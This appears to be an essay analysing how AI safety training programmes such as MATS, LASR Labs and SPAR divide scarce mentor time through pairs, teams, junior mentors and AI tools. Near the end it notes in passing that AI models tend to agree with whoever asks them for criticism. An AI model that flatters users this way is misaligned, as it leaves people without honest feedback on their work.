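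Some peers become collaborators. The median fellow that winter left with five more people they felt able to approach about a joint project, including researchers outside MATS. Remote fellows reported smaller increases, so being in Berkeley probably helped.

Fellows may also be too kind to each other. One fellow asked MATS's community manager whether to be positive or realistic about other people's projects. A fellow who hears only encouragement from peers may keep working on a weak idea until the mentor sees it.

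Organised peer activities also take up fellows' time. MATS ran seven weekly discussion groups on AI strategy that winter, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes plus reading. The median fellow attended four, and more than half would have preferred fewer. One said that each took about half a day, which became hard to spare as deadlines approached. Another liked the groups because fellows met people they would not otherwise have talked to. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in.

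### Working in pairs

Neel Nanda builds peer support into the research itself. In the Winter 2023-24 training phase, participants programmed together for three weeks and spent the next two in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda chose who would continue based mainly on how well they did in the sprint, and successful pairs carried the same project into the main programme. Partners therefore had two weeks to find out whether they could work together before committing to ten more. However, a good applicant with a poor partner might not have been selected.

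For the programme that began in January 2026, Nanda planned to take about eight fellows and meet each pair for 90 minutes a week. Four pairs would need six hours of meetings a week, which would give eight people working alone only 45 minutes each. Pairing doubles the time each fellow spends meeting with Nanda, and between meetings each fellow has a partner who knows the project well enough to notice mistakes.

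### Team projects at LASR Labs

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts its participants in teams of three or four, each with one supervisor. The programme grew out of a 2023 summer scheme run by AI Safety Hub (2023), in which 22 people worked in five groups on five papers. That was 4.4 participants per supervisor, the same ratio as MATS in Summer 2022, but each supervisor had only one project to follow.

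LASR Labs now lasts 13 weeks, full time and in person. Participants spend the first week studying a handful of possible projects and judging how much each would matter if it succeeded. In 2024 there were about 12 to assess. They then state their preferences, and staff match them into teams. Each team has 12 weeks to write a paper and either post it as a preprint or submit it to a workshop or conference. Staff manage the teams and offer career coaching, workshops and help with productivity.

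The team starts with a project that someone has already scoped, staff keep it on schedule, and teammates can answer many technical questions. A fellow working alone might need a mentor for all of this, but the team's supervisor can concentrate on the research.

LASR Labs does not give supervisors' weekly hours in its calls for applicants, so it is unclear how much time supervision takes. One participant in an earlier cohort described a supervisor who was "very hands-on and made sure that we succeeded". If most supervisors work like that, the time they give may contribute as much to the programme's results as teamwork does.

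LASR teams have had good results. They had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of the most competitive in machine learning, and the organisers selected one of them for an oral presentation. LASR Labs also reported that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. If those are the same three papers, the cohort had six teams, or 18 to 24 people.

Publication rates make team programmes look more productive than they are, because one accepted paper gives three or four people a publication. MATS counts the share of fellows with at least one publication. By that measure, a programme with teams of four could reach 100% with a quarter as many papers as a programme where everyone works alone.

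LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, compared with about 80% at MATS. It doesn't explain how it counted them, so the difference may mean very little. Selection is a bigger problem, because many LASR Labs participants might have found jobs in the field anyway. The program chooses people through a skills assessment and an interview, and looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Past participants include engineers with ten years at Google and people with PhDs in physics or chemistry.

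Participants' ratings don't show which design is better either. On average, participants in LASR's 2024 programme rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.25 out of ten, and MATS fellows in Winter 2023-24 rated theirs at 9.2.

### Less senior mentors

LASR's supervisors often come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and similar organisations, so its teams still depend on people who are in short supply. A programme can find more mentors by accepting less experienced ones. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, does this and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

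SPAR typically looks for mentors with at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Applicants don't need to have mentored anyone before, and SPAR gives new mentors guidance. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows must propose projects close to their existing research. This rule is sensible because junior mentors are more likely to give good advice on problems they already know.

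SPAR asked mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week in spring 2026 and 2 to 15 in the previous round. These hours are split among all of a mentor's mentees, so they aren't comparable with the hour per fellow that MATS promises. A SPAR mentor with four hours and four mentees has an hour for each. But mentees work only 5 to 20 hours a week. An hour with a mentor is 10% of a 10-hour week and 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so a part-time mentee may get more guidance per hour of work than a full-time fellow. SPAR also requires regular written reports, which help mentors notice when a project has stalled.

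At AI Safety Camp, another part-time programme, the main source of guidance is the research lead, a team member who wrote the proposal and tracks the project's milestones. Each team also has a coordinator. In the 2024 edition, the organisers expected every member to work at least five hours a week and attend a weekly team meeting. A lead who is working on the project will probably notice a mistake sooner than a mentor who hears about it once a week. But the lead may be the least likely to notice a flaw in their own proposal, and the team may have nobody more senior to ask.

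In university research groups, a professor often sets the direction while a PhD student or postdoc supervises undergraduates from day to day. One MATS fellow in Winter 2023-24 had a similar arrangement. The fellow valued the mentor's advice on which directions to pursue, and learned a lot of software engineering from the mentor's collaborator. This seems a good way to divide the work, because a mentor with years of experience can often give advice on directions in minutes, while teaching someone to train a model takes hours.

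But a junior mentor's reference is worth less, because employers want one from someone they trust. Employers told MATS that generic academic recommendations are little use. A fellow supervised mainly by a PhD student would still need someone better known who has seen enough of the work to vouch for it.

Junior researchers can become supervisors fairly quickly. Felix Hofstätter took part in the 2023 AI Safety Hub programme and has since supervised a LASR team while at Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. We can't infer from one career how often this happens, but it suggests that programmes can add to the supply of mentors within a few years.

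### Dividing four hours a week

A mentor with four hours a week and four fellows could meet with each fellow alone, put them in pairs or have them all work on one project.

| Arrangement | Projects | Mentor hours per project each week | Hours each fellow spends with the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fellows working alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One team of four | 1 | 4 | 4 |

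Over 12 weeks, the team's project gets 48 hours of the mentor's time, compared with 12 for each solo project. The mentor has only one set of results to understand and could meet the team for an hour on four days a week. A mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed for a week would then last a day or two.

The drawback of a team project is that it replaces four solo projects. If each solo project had a 40% chance of producing a publishable result, the four would produce 1.6 on average. To match them, even a team that was certain to succeed would need to write a paper worth 1.6 solo papers. That is quite possible, since four people can run more experiments and check each other's work, but difficult. The team's members also spend a combined 16 hours in meetings each week, compared with four hours in total for the solo fellows.

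Teams look better if the aim is to train people. A fellow in a team of four spends four times as long with the mentor as one mentored alone, so they learn just as much overall if each shared hour teaches them a quarter as much as a private hour. I expect most shared hours to teach at least that much, as long as the fellow follows the whole project and not just their own part.

The mentor could also meet with the team for only two hours a week, which would still double the contact each fellow gets and free two hours for the mentor's own research. Two pairs would need the full four hours to give each fellow the same contact, but they would produce two projects.

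### The costs of working in a team

A team of four has six working relationships, compared with one in a pair, and any of them can go wrong. One MATS fellow credited a research manager with resolving "major issues with group dynamics", and another praised a mentor for dealing with team dynamics as well as technical design. If nobody else handles such problems, the mentor has to, which uses up the time that the team was meant to save. Teams in MARS, a part-time programme, meet weekly with both mentors and research managers, which should help.

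Members of a team also get less practice choosing a direction. At LASR Labs they spend a week comparing projects, but after that four people share each decision about what to try next or when to give up. The most confident member could easily end up making most of these decisions.

Fellows who work alone don't always choose their own topics, so the contrast between team and solo projects is smaller than it looks. At MATS in Winter 2023-24, mentors most commonly shaped the fellow's choice of project, and some assigned topics or offered a list. A LASR participant who has just compared several projects may have had more practice judging research ideas than a fellow who was assigned a topic.

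Joint papers make it harder to tell what each person can do, and employers already have trouble judging independence. A supervisor's reference can provide this information if it describes the individual's work. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would be especially useful for people whose only paper has four authors.

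Employers can also test applicants directly. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how a new group in London paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals anonymously. Andrew Draganov, who had taken part in LASR Labs, found this test and the references the two most informative parts of the hiring process. Applicants had to identify a gap in current research and explain how they would tackle it, a skill that fellows who worked in a team may have practised less than solo fellows.

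Team projects teach some things that solo projects can't. The employers MATS interviewed wanted people who could coordinate with others and find their way around large shared codebases. They recommended that fellows get experience of team engineering projects, which someone working alone for 12 weeks would largely miss.

### Can AI tools replace some supervision?

Unlike mentors, AI tools are available at any hour. They can explain an unfamiliar method, find bugs and criticise a draft before the mentor sees it. Some programmes already teach fellows to use these tools. LASR Labs, for example, offered its summer 2026 participants guidance on automating research workflows.

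The evidence on whether AI tools can replace supervision is indirect. In the late-2025 interviews, MATS heard that senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers could tell when AI-written code was badly designed and explain how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically and built tangled programs that someone later had to rewrite. A fellow who relies on AI because their mentor is busy could easily make the same mistake.

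This finding applies more to engineering than to research. Badly designed code in a company's product can cause trouble for years, while the code for a fellow's experiment may only need to work for a few months. AI models have also improved a lot since those interviews, so accepting their code without much checking probably causes fewer problems now. I would still worry about a fellow who can't tell whether an experiment measured what it was supposed to, because code that runs without errors can still measure the wrong thing.

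Faster coding can both reduce and increase a fellow's need for a mentor. A fellow who can test an idea in a day wastes less time when it fails, and may need less advice before trying it. But the same fellow can bring five experiments to the weekly meeting instead of one, which gives the mentor more to check in the same hour.

Newcomers find it harder to use an AI tool for advice on what to work on. A model may well give better criticism than another fellow, but models tend to agree with the person asking. One way around this is to present the draft as someone else's and ask for its flaws. The fellow still has to decide which criticisms matter, which a newcomer may not yet have the judgement to do.

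The employers MATS interviewed expect that judgement to become more valuable. They thought that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems. Draganov likewise thought that writing a proposal resembled the work researchers now do with AI coding tools. If they are right, mentors should spend less of their hour on code and more on which experiments to run and why. Mentors will still need to know the fellow's work well enough to write a reference.
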